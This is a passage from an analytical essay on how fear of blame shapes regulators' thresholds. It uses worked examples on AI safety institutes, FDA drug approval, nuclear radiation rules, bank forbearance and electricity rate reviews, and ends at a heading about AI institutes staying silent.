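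Calling either agency biased assumes that M is nine times F. Someone who thought a missed hazard was 36 times as bad as a false alarm would choose the first agency's threshold even without considering blame. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about rules for choosing which companies to audit, where some people would rather tolerate unnecessary audits and others would rather tolerate missed dangers. Even experienced regulators differ. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American rules require the risk of reactor failure to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year, while the French limit is ten times stricter. That difference alone doesn't show that either limit is wrong. Behrens and Özcan describe the acceptable level of risk as largely a judgment about trade-offs, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider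 regulators the most legitimate bodies to make it. Until somebody states how much worse a missed hazard is for the public than a false alarm, a critic can say that blame influences an agency but not that its threshold is wrong.

### Why some mistakes bring more blame

Superiors can't check every decision, so they often wait for complaints. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) examines what happens when the people complaining have their own interests. Someone wrongly refused a benefit will object, but someone who wrongly receives one will keep quiet. Officials can therefore avoid scrutiny by giving people what they want. A police officer, for example, can avoid a complaint of wrongful arrest by not making the arrest. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) compares the situation to a shop assistant who makes random errors with change and whose customers point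 out the ones that leave them short.

The developer is an AI safety institute's closest equivalent to a customer. Developers will complain if a false alarm loses them sales, but they have no reason to ask for a second look when a dangerous model passes. This would raise the institute's threshold for flagging a model. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that even public-spirited officials may make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes out of public view. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, adds that regulators on short contracts have more reason to avoid decisions that a company would publicly attack as incompetent, because they will soon need another job.

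Prendergast assumes that people complain only when an official has made a mistake against them. But a developer might object to every restriction, including the correct ones, and the public never sees the attack that a correct restriction prevented. If so, the agency in the second example above would receive 1 unit of blame whenever it restricted a model but only 0.9 units for allowing one that was certain to be dangerous, so it would never restrict anything.

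The victims of a missed hazard can complain too, and after a large and obvious disaster they would probably attract far more attention than a developer with a delayed product. Complaints push toward leniency only if the harm from missed hazards is hard to see or to connect with the agency.

### From a probability to a test score

Evaluators see test scores rather than probabilities, and dangerous and harmless models can get the same score. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 models a test of ten hacking tasks, and 200 of them are in fact dangerous:

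| Tasks solved | Harmless models | Dangerous models | Chance that a model with this score is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| 3–4 | 240 | 16 | 6% |
| 5–6 | 110 | 40 | 27% |
| 7–8 | 40 | 70 | 64% |
| 9–10 | 10 | 70 | 88% |

With a decision threshold of 0.10, the agency should restrict every model that solves five or more tasks. It would miss 20 dangerous models and restrict 160 harmless ones, for a public loss of 20 × 9 + 160 × 1 = 340. The agency with a threshold of 0.03 would restrict models that solve three or more tasks. It would miss 4 dangerous models and restrict 400 harmless ones, for a loss of 436. The agency with a threshold of 0.53 would restrict models that solve seven or more tasks. It would miss 60 dangerous models and restrict 50 harmless ones, for a loss of 590. The last two agencies minimize their own blame, but they leave the public worse off than a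 threshold of 0.10 would.

Swets and colleagues give a general formula for the best cutoff. When correct decisions cost nothing, it comes to

(harmless models / dangerous models) × (F / M)

In the example, this is 800/200 × 1/9, or about 0.44. The agency should restrict a model if dangerous models are at least 0.44 times as likely as harmless ones to get that model's score.

The formula also shows why a high test cutoff doesn't prove leniency. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, and the test worked as before. Among models that solved five or six tasks, only about 3 percent would be dangerous, compared with 12.5 percent of those that solved seven or eight. The right cutoff would move from five tasks to seven, although neither the consequences of a mistake nor the blame for it had changed. An outsider who knows only that an agency starts restricting at seven tasks can't tell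 whether it is lenient or believes that dangerous models are rare.

In real tests, evaluators don't know beforehand which models are dangerous. Koessler and colleagues recommend building a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to actual harm. Evaluators first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use the model to estimate what level of capability would exceed it. Koessler and colleagues think this estimate should inform the choice of a capability threshold but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also warn that risk thresholds give companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Officials could also produce low estimates. For example, an agency with a fixed threshold of 10 percent could revise its estimate from 12 percent to 8 percent to avoid a fight with a developer.

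### When the costs are unknown or enormous

The rule assumes that someone knows M and F, but M is far from known. In the most detailed recent attempt to estimate part of it, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take each type of cyberattack and multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their values for the effect of AI are their own provisional judgments. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number.

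If M were uncertain by the same factor of ten, say between 3 and 30 when F is 1, the public's threshold could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.25. The cautious agency's threshold of 0.03 would then be hard to criticize, but the lenient agency's 0.53 would still be well above that range.

Anterola and colleagues set their lowest proposed threshold at the point where a model completes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. They don't base it on the dollar estimates. One of their reasons for choosing it is that a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a particular success rate, which somebody would have to defend. This is sensible if companies are to agree on a common standard. But an official worried about blame would also look for a boundary that is easy to defend, and such a boundary could still be in the wrong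 place.

The size of M also depends on what people compare the model with. Many developers count only the risk a model adds to a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if the baseline keeps shifting, total risk can grow undetected. Each new model would seem to add little harm, so M would look small and the threshold would rise even if nobody were thinking about blame.

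Catastrophes cause a different problem, because harm can keep growing after blame has reached its limit. A government can fire an official or abolish an agency only once. Suppose the worst punishment is equivalent to 20 units of harm, and people trace every missed hazard and false alarm to the official responsible. If a missed hazard would do 9 units of harm, the official and the public have the same threshold, 0.10. If it would do 900, the public's threshold falls to about 0.001, but the official's falls only to 1/21, or about 0.05. Fear of blame would leave this official far too lenient about the largest disasters. However, no current test could reliably tell a 0.1 percent chance of danger from a 1 percent chance, so even an official who ignored blame would have trouble applying the public's threshold.

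### Shared and misjudged blame

Several bodies may share the blame for one decision. If a body's share is the same for both mistakes, its threshold doesn't change. But an institute that advised against a release may get all the blame for a false alarm, while after a missed hazard people may also blame the developer, the minister and the attacker. If the institute received a quarter of the blame for missed hazards and all of it for false alarms, its threshold would be 1/3.25, or about 0.31.

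Officials also have to guess how much blame they will face. An official who has just seen a colleague dismissed over a missed hazard may overestimate m and become too cautious, even if such dismissals are rare. Staff at a new institute that has never had a scandal have little experience to base a guess on. The formula can therefore predict officials' behavior only if m and f stand for the blame they expect.

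### Conditions that predict each direction

Outsiders can't measure m and f directly, but they can look for conditions that should affect them:

| Condition | Points to over-caution | Points to leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a missed hazard | Sudden, public and clearly linked to one model | Gradual, secret, or possible with many other models |
| Who loses from a false alarm | Scattered users who don't know what they missed | One company that knows its losses and can publicize them |
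| The agency's role | Its name is on a public approval | It gives private advice and someone else decides |
| Timing | Harm would appear while the same officials are in charge | Harm would appear after they have left |
| What the agency needs | Support from politicians who fear a disaster | Access to models, or future jobs, that companies control |

These conditions will often conflict. For example, an institute might give only private advice, which points to leniency, about a model that could cause a sudden and obvious disaster, which points to over-caution. The table doesn't show which condition would matter more.

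Researchers should therefore record the conditions and a prediction before they look at an agency's decisions. If they inferred from a low threshold that missed hazards must be highly traceable, the theory would fit any result. A threshold that becomes stricter after a widely reported attack is also hard to interpret, because the attack both makes missed hazards more traceable and gives officials new information about the danger. A better test would be a change in who has to sign the decisions while the models, the tests and the estimates of harm stayed the same.

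## When does blame make regulators too cautious?

Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have argued for more than fifty years that it is too cautious, because deaths caused by an approved drug are easier to trace than deaths caused by a delay. When an approved drug kills someone, the victim's prescription can link the death to the drug. But if someone dies while the FDA is still reviewing a drug that would have saved them, the death certificate lists only the disease, and the family may never learn that the drug existed. The agency can therefore expect far more blame for a bad approval than for a late one.

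In *Deadly Overcaution*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, asks how many people died waiting for each important new drug on the day before its approval.

American drug law grew out of deaths that people could see. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, as Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024). Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The next major law, passed in 1962 after the discovery that thalidomide caused birth defects, required proof that drugs worked and gave the FDA 180 days instead of 60 to turn one down. Most of the affected children were born abroad, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug. She became a national hero because the births abroad showed Americans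 what she had prevented.

Two death tolls show how differently people treat the two kinds of error. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, reports that an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to it. The paper also cites an estimate that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, led to over 10,000 American deaths a year, though it warns that nobody has confirmed this with rigorous statistics. Vioxx became a national scandal, while the beta-blocker estimate is known mainly to people who study drug regulation.

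### What the 1962 law cost

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the harm caused by regulators' caution. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the 1962 drug law. His prediction was close to the old average, so he attributed nearly the whole drop to the law.

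Patients lose nothing if the missing drugs would not have worked. Peltzman used sales figures to test for this, reasoning that doctors would gradually stop prescribing useless drugs. He found little sign that sales had fallen away more often for drugs introduced before the law than for later ones. He concluded that the law had harmed patients on balance, by about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases.

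His method soon drew criticism, including a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. The sales test works only if doctors can tell from their own patients whether a drug is effective. They often can't, because many patients get better anyway, which is why researchers run controlled trials. Comparing the years before and after 1962 also mixes the law's effects with those of everything else that changed. Thalidomide may have made companies more careful even without the law, and chemists may already have found the easiest drugs. Economists who later used Britain as a comparison found that the productivity of drug research fell in both countries but fell further in the United States, so the law probably caused some of the American decline, but not all of it.

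According to a 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, policymakers had given such studies an "exceedingly chilly reception". More recent evidence supports Peltzman's general point that delay is harmful. Casey Mulligan's *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the economy.

None of this shows that officials were avoiding blame. Congress wrote the 1962 law, and an FDA that applied it faithfully would have approved fewer drugs even if no reviewer had worried about a scandal.

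### Reputation and approval times

Carpenter's work on the FDA addresses officials' motives more directly. In *Reputation and Power* he argues that approving a drug puts the agency's reputation at risk in a way that waiting does not. The FDA can approve a delayed drug later, but it can't withdraw an approved one without drawing attention to its own mistake. In a 2004 model summarized by Carpenter and Ting, a regulator who keeps receiving test results may delay a good drug but eventually approves it. This kind of caution would lengthen approval times but barely affect the number of rejected drugs.

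Approval times suggest that the FDA responds to patients waiting for drugs. Carpenter reported in 2002 that it approved drugs faster for diseases with more media coverage and for those with wealthier patient organizations. The theory predicts this, since organized patients can make a delay embarrassing. But newspapers and donors also focus more on serious diseases, where there are good medical reasons to hurry. Carpenter also found faster approvals for diseases that kept people in hospital longer.

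AIDS activists were the most dramatic example in the 1980s and 1990s. They were young, organized and dying in public, and they demanded access to experimental drugs. Before that, according to a speaker quoted in *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation*, FDA officials "didn't realize they were protecting people to death". By 2008, Carpenter described pressure against delay as routine. He told Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* that when the FDA misses a review deadline, investors, financial analysts and patient groups all start to criticize it.

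Some of the delay came from a shortage of staff, so a slow agency isn't necessarily afraid of blame. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional employees. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting targets for review times. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* attributes about two thirds of the drop to that law and its 1997 renewal. The targets and the new staff arrived together, so the figures don't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra staff.

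### How caution changes what companies submit

In the previous section's calculations, the set of AI models that an agency tests was fixed. But drug companies decide what to submit based partly on how strict they expect the regulator to be. Carpenter and Ting modeled this decision in 2007.

In the model, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does. It can run up to two experiments, whose results are public, and can submit the product or give up after either one. Experiments and submissions cost money. The company earns more from a better product. The regulator also values quality but subtracts an amount k, which represents its caution, so it approves the product only when it expects the quality to exceed k.

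For example, suppose a drug's quality is the share of patients it helps, and consider companies that have each run one successful experiment. Good drugs are now expected to help 36.4 percent of patients and mediocre ones 27.3 percent, but only the companies know which kind they have. The regulator requires 32 percent. If it approved everything, all the companies with mediocre drugs would apply and bring the average below 32 percent, but if it rejected everything, it would lose the good drugs. In equilibrium, it approves just enough applications that a company with a mediocre drug gains nothing by applying now instead of running another experiment. Some of these companies apply and some don't, so that 52 percent of applications are for good drugs and the average quality is exactly 32 percent.

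If the regulator becomes more cautious and requires 33 percent, the share of good drugs among the applications has to rise to 63 percent. All of the improvement comes from companies with mediocre drugs that decide not to apply yet. The approval rate stays the same, because in this version of the model it depends on the companies' costs and not on k, so an observer who looked only at that rate would miss the change.

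The stricter standard also makes each rejection more likely to be a mistake. The pool of applications improves, but the regulator still can't tell the two kinds of drug apart, so 63 percent of the applications it rejects are now for good drugs, compared with 52 percent before.

Carpenter and Ting also tested the model's predictions about which companies' drugs would turn out badly. One sign of a bad approval was a serious change to the drug's label after approval, which half of 196 drugs from 1976 to 1985 needed. The other was withdrawal from at least one other highly developed country, which happened to 6 percent of 1,071 later drugs. The model predicts that when a large company has spent a long time developing a drug, more experience should mean fewer bad approvals, and both datasets supported this. It predicts that experience has the opposite effect when development is short, but the support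 for that was mixed.

The tests support the idea that companies' choices shape a regulator's errors, but they don't measure blame. Carpenter and Ting also studied only bad approvals, because good drugs that every country rejected hardly appear in the data. Those rejections are also hard for the public to see, so officials are more likely to be blamed for bad approvals.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

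A company that wants approval usually has to show in a trial that its drug beats a placebo or an existing treatment. By convention, the trial must be designed so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing. In a 2015 working paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo asked whether 2.5 percent is the right figure. They published a revised version with Leah Isakov.

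They looked for the error rate and trial size that would do the least total harm to patients. Approving a useless drug exposes people to side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them with their disease. They scored both harms from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death), using statistics on death and disability in the United States in 2010. Side effects scored 0.07 for every drug. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, so for each patient, wrongly rejecting a drug for it was about ten times as bad as wrongly approving one. Prostate cancer scored 0.05, so wrongly approving a drug for it was slightly worse than wrongly rejecting one. They also counted harm during the trial itself, since a larger trial delays a good drug for everyone.

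| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives similar final figures of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the working paper, the usual 2.5 percent threshold was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for 5. Those five include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, which affect tens of millions of Americans.

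The pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers, which depend on the assumption that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best error rate for that disease would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. Prostate cancer scores low because the average covers millions of men, many with mild disease, so a drug for its deadly late stages should face a much looser rule. The FDA also considers more than one number. It has faster routes for serious diseases, although Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different statistical threshold in the published descriptions of them.

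Blame avoidance explains these results only in part. An agency that feared only bad approvals would probably be too strict about every disease, and it would be unlikely to be too lax about diabetes, where a harmful drug could injure many people. A single rule for all diseases does appeal to a worried official, who can defend it without saying how much worse one error is than the other. But according to Montazerhodjat and Lo, these standards came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and people may simply have kept using them out of habit. The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence and would make it easier to tailor the standard to the drug.

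### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators face an even starker imbalance. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima are famous, but nobody can identify which people died from the smoke of coal plants that cancelled reactors would have replaced.

Critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) claim that its safety demands keep growing because nothing forces it to weigh them against their cost. They mainly object to a rule, known as ALARA, that requires plants, hospitals and universities to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Fixed dose limits also apply. The limits for workers are an actual risk threshold, which the NRC set in 1991 so that a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in jobs without radiation. ALARA requires operators to go below the limits wherever they reasonably can. The critics worry that "reasonable"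 comes to mean whatever a plant can afford, so that any saving elsewhere pays for more protection against ever smaller risks.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now partly agrees. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule it proposed in July 2026, describes "unnecessary conservatism and excessive subjectivity" in the agency's own requirements for very low doses. The admission is unusual, but the NRC made it after the president had ordered it to reconsider the principle.

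There are also good reasons to doubt the critics' account. The written rules do include a cost test. "Reasonably" allows operators to consider expense, and the NRC must generally show that a new demand on an existing plant is worth its cost, unless it considers the demand necessary for adequate protection. The NRC also estimates that the proposed rule would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the country's 94 or so operating reactors, each would save only about $100,000. The estimate leaves out benefits the agency couldn't quantify, and the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects companies designing new, smaller reactors to gain more than existing plants (McDermott 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). Still, one would expect larger savings if low-dose rules were a major reason for the price of nuclear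 power. Similarly, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that safety regulation explained only part of the increase in the cost of a reactor's containment building, which had more than doubled since 1976.

The reforms began with the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 to speed up reactor deployment. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules. In April 2026 the NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) loosened the rules for licensing hearings. On July 1 the agency proposed both the radiation rule and a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. In *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, Patel (2026) called the overhaul possibly the most consequential in a generation. Another rule lets companies reuse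 safety reviews by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The American Institute of Physics reported that officials expected to complete the July rules in November.

The radiation proposal removes ALARA but keeps the dose limits and the scientific model behind it, in which every additional dose adds some cancer risk. Nieh said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that if no dose is completely safe, operators should still have to reduce doses below the limits. Joslin, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Don't scrap ALARA*, would modernize the principle instead. The science has not fundamentally changed, as they point out, but the law and the politics around it have.

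The NRC's caution therefore never depended on science alone, since a president could reduce it without any change in the science. The reforms do not prove that the old level of caution was too high, or that officials had been protecting themselves. The president made the agency face consequences for delay, as the theory of blame requires, but he also gave it a direct order, which even an agency unconcerned about blame would have obeyed.

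### Perhaps the public wants this caution

Public preferences would also explain much of the same evidence. People may care more about deaths that a regulator permits than about deaths it fails to prevent, or may want extra protection from disasters they can't control. In that case, an official who demands more safety than a count of lives would justify is doing what the public wants. Carpenter and Ting allow for this in their model, where k can represent the margin of safety that a risk-averse citizen or legislature would demand. The same value of k could also reflect a reviewer's fear of losing a job, so the model can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

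One way to separate the explanations is to ask the people affected. Researchers have put patients' risk preferences into a calculation like Montazerhodjat and Lo's, for a hypothetical trial of a heart failure device. The best error rate was 3.2 percent, so the usual 2.5 percent is only slightly more cautious than the patients would want. A similar study of pancreatic cancer patients would be a harder test, because the conventional rule seems much too cautious for that disease. But preferences can't settle everything, since patients, taxpayers and people living near a reactor may want different things.

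Another test would compare harms that are equally bad but not equally easy to trace. For example, two drugs might each kill 50 people a year, one by causing a rare liver failure that doctors would immediately connect to it, and the other by slightly raising the rate of ordinary heart attacks. An agency that fears blame has a reason to treat the first drug more strictly, while a public that cares about deaths has no reason to want that. If regulators consistently demanded more evidence for drugs with distinctive side effects, after allowing for how easily a trial could detect them, that would be hard to explain as public preference. None of the studies above made this comparison.

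### From drugs to AI models

Several politicians and AI executives have proposed that governments approve advanced AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a license based partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying the FDA's system would suit AI poorly, for four reasons that also affect how blame would work.

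First, an AI product is hard to define. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a developer or user can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or build it into another product. After an accident, an institute could plausibly say that it had tested something else. Carpenter and Ezell also stress deep uncertainty about the harms. Montazerhodjat and Lo could look up how many people die of pancreatic cancer, but nobody has comparable statistics for an AI catastrophe, so neither the institute nor its critics can calculate the right error rate.

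A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, while an AI model that helps an attacker hurts people who never used it. Many parties also share the work of building, adapting and running a model, and any of them could have caused the harm. Both features make it harder to connect a victim with an official's decision. The pressure that made the FDA cautious may therefore be weaker at an AI safety institute, except after a disaster that investigators could clearly link to one model.

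*Certified Safe* makes a more optimistic case for approval. It argues that developers build models in similar stages, that few models are powerful enough to need review, and that a license requirement would push companies to reveal what they know about their products' dangers. But it acknowledges that companies might use an unapproved model internally, and that nobody yet has reliable experiments to show that a model is safe.

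Carpenter and Ting's lesson about submissions also applies to AI safety institutes, but under voluntary testing it may have the opposite effect. A drug company that expects the FDA to reject its product can hold it back, and then no patient takes it. A developer that expects an unwelcome result from Britain's AISI or its American counterpart can decline the test and, unless another law prohibits it, release the model anyway. A stricter institute might then test safer models on average because the developers expecting the worst results had stopped submitting theirs.

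## When does blame make regulators too lenient or silent?

Critics of bank supervisors make the opposite complaint to critics of the FDA. They say supervisors see a bank getting into trouble and wait. Economists call it forbearance when a supervisor delays acting on a problem it has seen or suspects. Many American savings and loans, which were lenders specializing in mortgages, failed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. *The Economics of Bank Regulation* (Bhattacharya, Boot and Thakor, 1995) cites an estimate that these lenders' debts may have exceeded their assets by as much as $200 billion, or over $2,000 per American household. Many people thought delays in closing them had made the losses worse.

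### Why a supervisor might keep a failing bank open

Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, who co-wrote the survey, offered an explanation in 1993. In the first of their model's two periods, the people who control a bank choose how risky its investments will be, and the supervisor can check the choice and demand a change. When the investments pay off, the supervisor sees how much capital the bank has left, meaning its assets minus what it owes depositors, and either closes the bank or lets it operate for a second period.

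The government insures all deposits in the model, so depositors have no reason to watch the bank. The owners keep the profits while the insurer covers most of the losses, which makes gambling attractive to a bank with little capital. Suppose a bank has assets of €100 million. It can play safe and end up with the same amount, or take a gamble that leaves it with €120 million or €60 million, with equal probability. The gamble loses €10 million on average. But if the bank owes depositors €98 million, its owners get €2 million by playing safe and an average of €11 million by gambling, because they keep €22 million if they win and lose only their €2 million stake if they don't. If the bank owes €70 million, the owners get €30 million by playing safe and an average of €25 million by gambling, so they play safe.

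With these numbers, the owners gamble whenever the bank's capital is below €20 million. A supervisor who cared only about the public would close the bank once capital fell below that level.

Boot and Thakor's supervisor also wants a reputation for good monitoring, and a failed bank suggests that the supervisor missed risky investments in the first period. Suppose people think the supervisor is equally likely to be good or poor at monitoring, and that 5 percent of banks fail under a good supervisor and 15 percent under a poor one. After a closure, people lower their estimate of the chance that the supervisor is good from 50 to 25 percent. If the supervisor waits, people see no bad news, and the bank might win its gamble. The supervisor therefore closes banks later than would be best for the public, perhaps when capital has fallen to €10 million. Bankers who expect this take more risk in the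 first period, so the leniency also affects banks that are still healthy.

Delaying action protects a bank supervisor from blame only while outsiders can't see the bank's true condition. In *Masters of Illusion*, Kane (2020) argues that policymakers want accounting rules flexible enough to let bankers and regulators release bad news slowly, particularly about very large banks. If he is right, withholding bad news makes it easier for supervisors to delay action, and delaying gives them more reason to withhold it.

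A supervisor may also have good reasons to delay closing a weak bank. *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) models a supervisor who cares only about the public. Closing a bank still reveals that the supervisor is worse at screening banks than people had thought, so depositors start to doubt every other bank that the same supervisor approved, and may withdraw their money from banks that are worth keeping open. Secretly supporting the weak bank can prevent this. Morrison and White point out that depositors rushed to withdraw money from the British bank Northern Rock in 2007 after the Bank of England announced emergency lending to it, while two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret loans and had no such run.

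In the model, secrecy is useful only to a supervisor with a middling reputation. If the reputation is strong, the other banks will survive even if the news gets out. If it is weak, the public is better off if the supervisor cannot rescue banks in secret, because people who expect cover-ups are less willing to deposit money. A selfish supervisor and a public-spirited one can act the same way, so a delay doesn't reveal the motive for it.

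### Bank failures and elections

Researchers can use election dates to look for political motives in bank closures. An approaching election doesn't improve a failing bank's accounts, so supervisors who acted only on the accounts should close about as many failing banks before elections as after them.

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its license before an election than after one, and this difference remained after the study controlled for the state of the economy and of each bank.

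*Too Many to Fail?*, a companion paper by Brown and Dinç, uses the same data and gives more detail about the delays. Of the ten largest banks in each country in the sample, 164 were private at some point between 1994 and 2000, and governments took over or closed 40 of these. Those 40 had an average capital ratio of 4.4 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for the survivors, and were losing 1.9 percent of their assets a year. Unless nearly all the losses came in the final year, these banks had probably been losing money for several years before the government acted.

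Governments also waited longer to take over or close a bank when the country's other banks were weak. The rate of takeovers and closures was about 15 to 40 percent higher when the other banks were relatively healthy (at the 75th percentile) than when they were relatively weak (at the 25th). This may have little to do with blame. The effect was stronger in countries with large budget deficits, which suggests that some governments couldn't afford to deal with several banks at once.

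A later study of Russia gives weaker support to the political explanation. *The politics of bank failures in Russia* (Fungáčová, Karas and colleagues, 2022) used monthly data on over 1,400 banks and more than 700 failures, covering four presidential elections. Failures were less common in the 12 months before an election. But if officials were trying to avoid political damage, they should have been most reluctant to close the banks whose failure would upset the most people. Fungáčová and colleagues did not find this, and called their evidence mixed.

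The election studies all concern blame that voters might direct at politicians, while Boot and Thakor's model concerns the supervisor's own reputation. The studies show that political timing can affect whether a regulator acts on a known problem, but not that supervisors were hiding their earlier mistakes.

### Officials who want to avoid complaints

An official can also become lenient without a past mistake to hide. Clare Leaver's model of "minimal squawk" behavior explains how. Her main example is the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. A commission sets rates that let a company cover its costs and earn a fair return. If costs later fall, the company earns more than a fair return until somebody starts a formal review.

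The commission can be tough and start a review to lower the rates, or be generous and do nothing. A review wastes time and money if the company's costs haven't fallen, but doing nothing lets the company overcharge its customers if its costs have fallen.

In the model, only the company knows its true costs. The commissioner has an imperfect signal of them, and able commissioners have better signals. Commissioners want to make the right decision, but they also want future employers or professional peers to think they are able. The company takes advantage of this by publicizing any tough decision that turns out to be wrong and keeping quiet about generous ones.

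Suppose able commissioners read the costs correctly 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent of the time. Each commissioner knows which type they are, but outsiders think the two types are equally common. If everyone followed their signals, outsiders would put the chance that a commissioner is able at:

- 60 percent after a justified review
- 20 percent after an unjustified review
- 50 percent after the commissioner did nothing

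A less able commissioner whose signal indicates that costs have fallen can expect a reputation of 44 percent from starting a review (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20) and 50 percent from doing nothing. An able commissioner can expect 56 percent from a review. Concern for reputation therefore encourages the able commissioner to start a review and the less able one to do nothing.

But less able regulators can't all hide by never starting reviews. If they did, outsiders would assume that anyone who started a review was able, and the less able would be tempted to start one. In equilibrium, they sometimes ignore their signals, and they do so more often the more they care about reputation. The company then gets more lenient decisions than it should, even without bribing anyone.

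The bias arises because only one kind of mistake gets publicity. Leaver shows that if outsiders learned about both kinds, less able commissioners could not avoid exposure by being generous and would follow their signals. If outsiders learned only about the generous mistakes, the bias would reverse and make commissioners too tough. This second case resembles that of a drug reviewer whose bad approvals make the news but whose unnecessary delays do not.

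### What happened when commissioners served longer terms

Nobody can directly observe how much a commissioner cares about reputation, so Leaver used term length as a proxy. A commissioner on a short term needs another job sooner and has fewer years in office to enjoy having done the current one well. In her formula, lengthening the term from five years to six reduces the weight of reputation by about a sixth, assuming a discount rate of 5 percent a year. She predicted that longer terms would lead to more reviews when companies' costs were falling.

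Bribery would produce the opposite pattern. Longer terms give a company and a commissioner time to build trust, which should make corrupt arrangements easier and reviews rarer.

Leaver compared the two predictions using data on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Reviews were more common where regulators served longer terms. In the 2007 version of her paper, moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points for the companies whose operating expenses had fallen most, and there was no increase for those whose expenses had risen most.

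Five states also changed their terms during the period, nearly all by shortening them. Pennsylvania, for example, cut its terms from ten years to five in 1986. In these five states, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 percent in 1982 to 5 percent in 1990. In states that kept terms of six years or more, it fell from 57 to 25 percent. The difference is large, but it is based on few states and was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

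As Leaver expected, the average household electricity price was lower where terms were longer, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour for each extra year. She estimated the saving at about $20 per household per year, but this assumes that a household used over 30,000 kilowatt-hours a year. American homes typically used about a third of that, so the saving was probably closer to $7.

The records don't consistently show whether the company or the commission asked for a review, and companies usually want reviews in order to raise their rates. But bills were lower, which would be surprising if companies had requested most of the extra reviews. Another problem is that commissioners on longer terms may start more reviews because they have learned how. Leaver observed that reviews dropped immediately after states shortened terms, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. But she could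 not follow individual commissioners, so she could not rule out learning. Her evidence against the bribery model is stronger than her evidence for her own model.

### Why an AI safety institute might stay quiet

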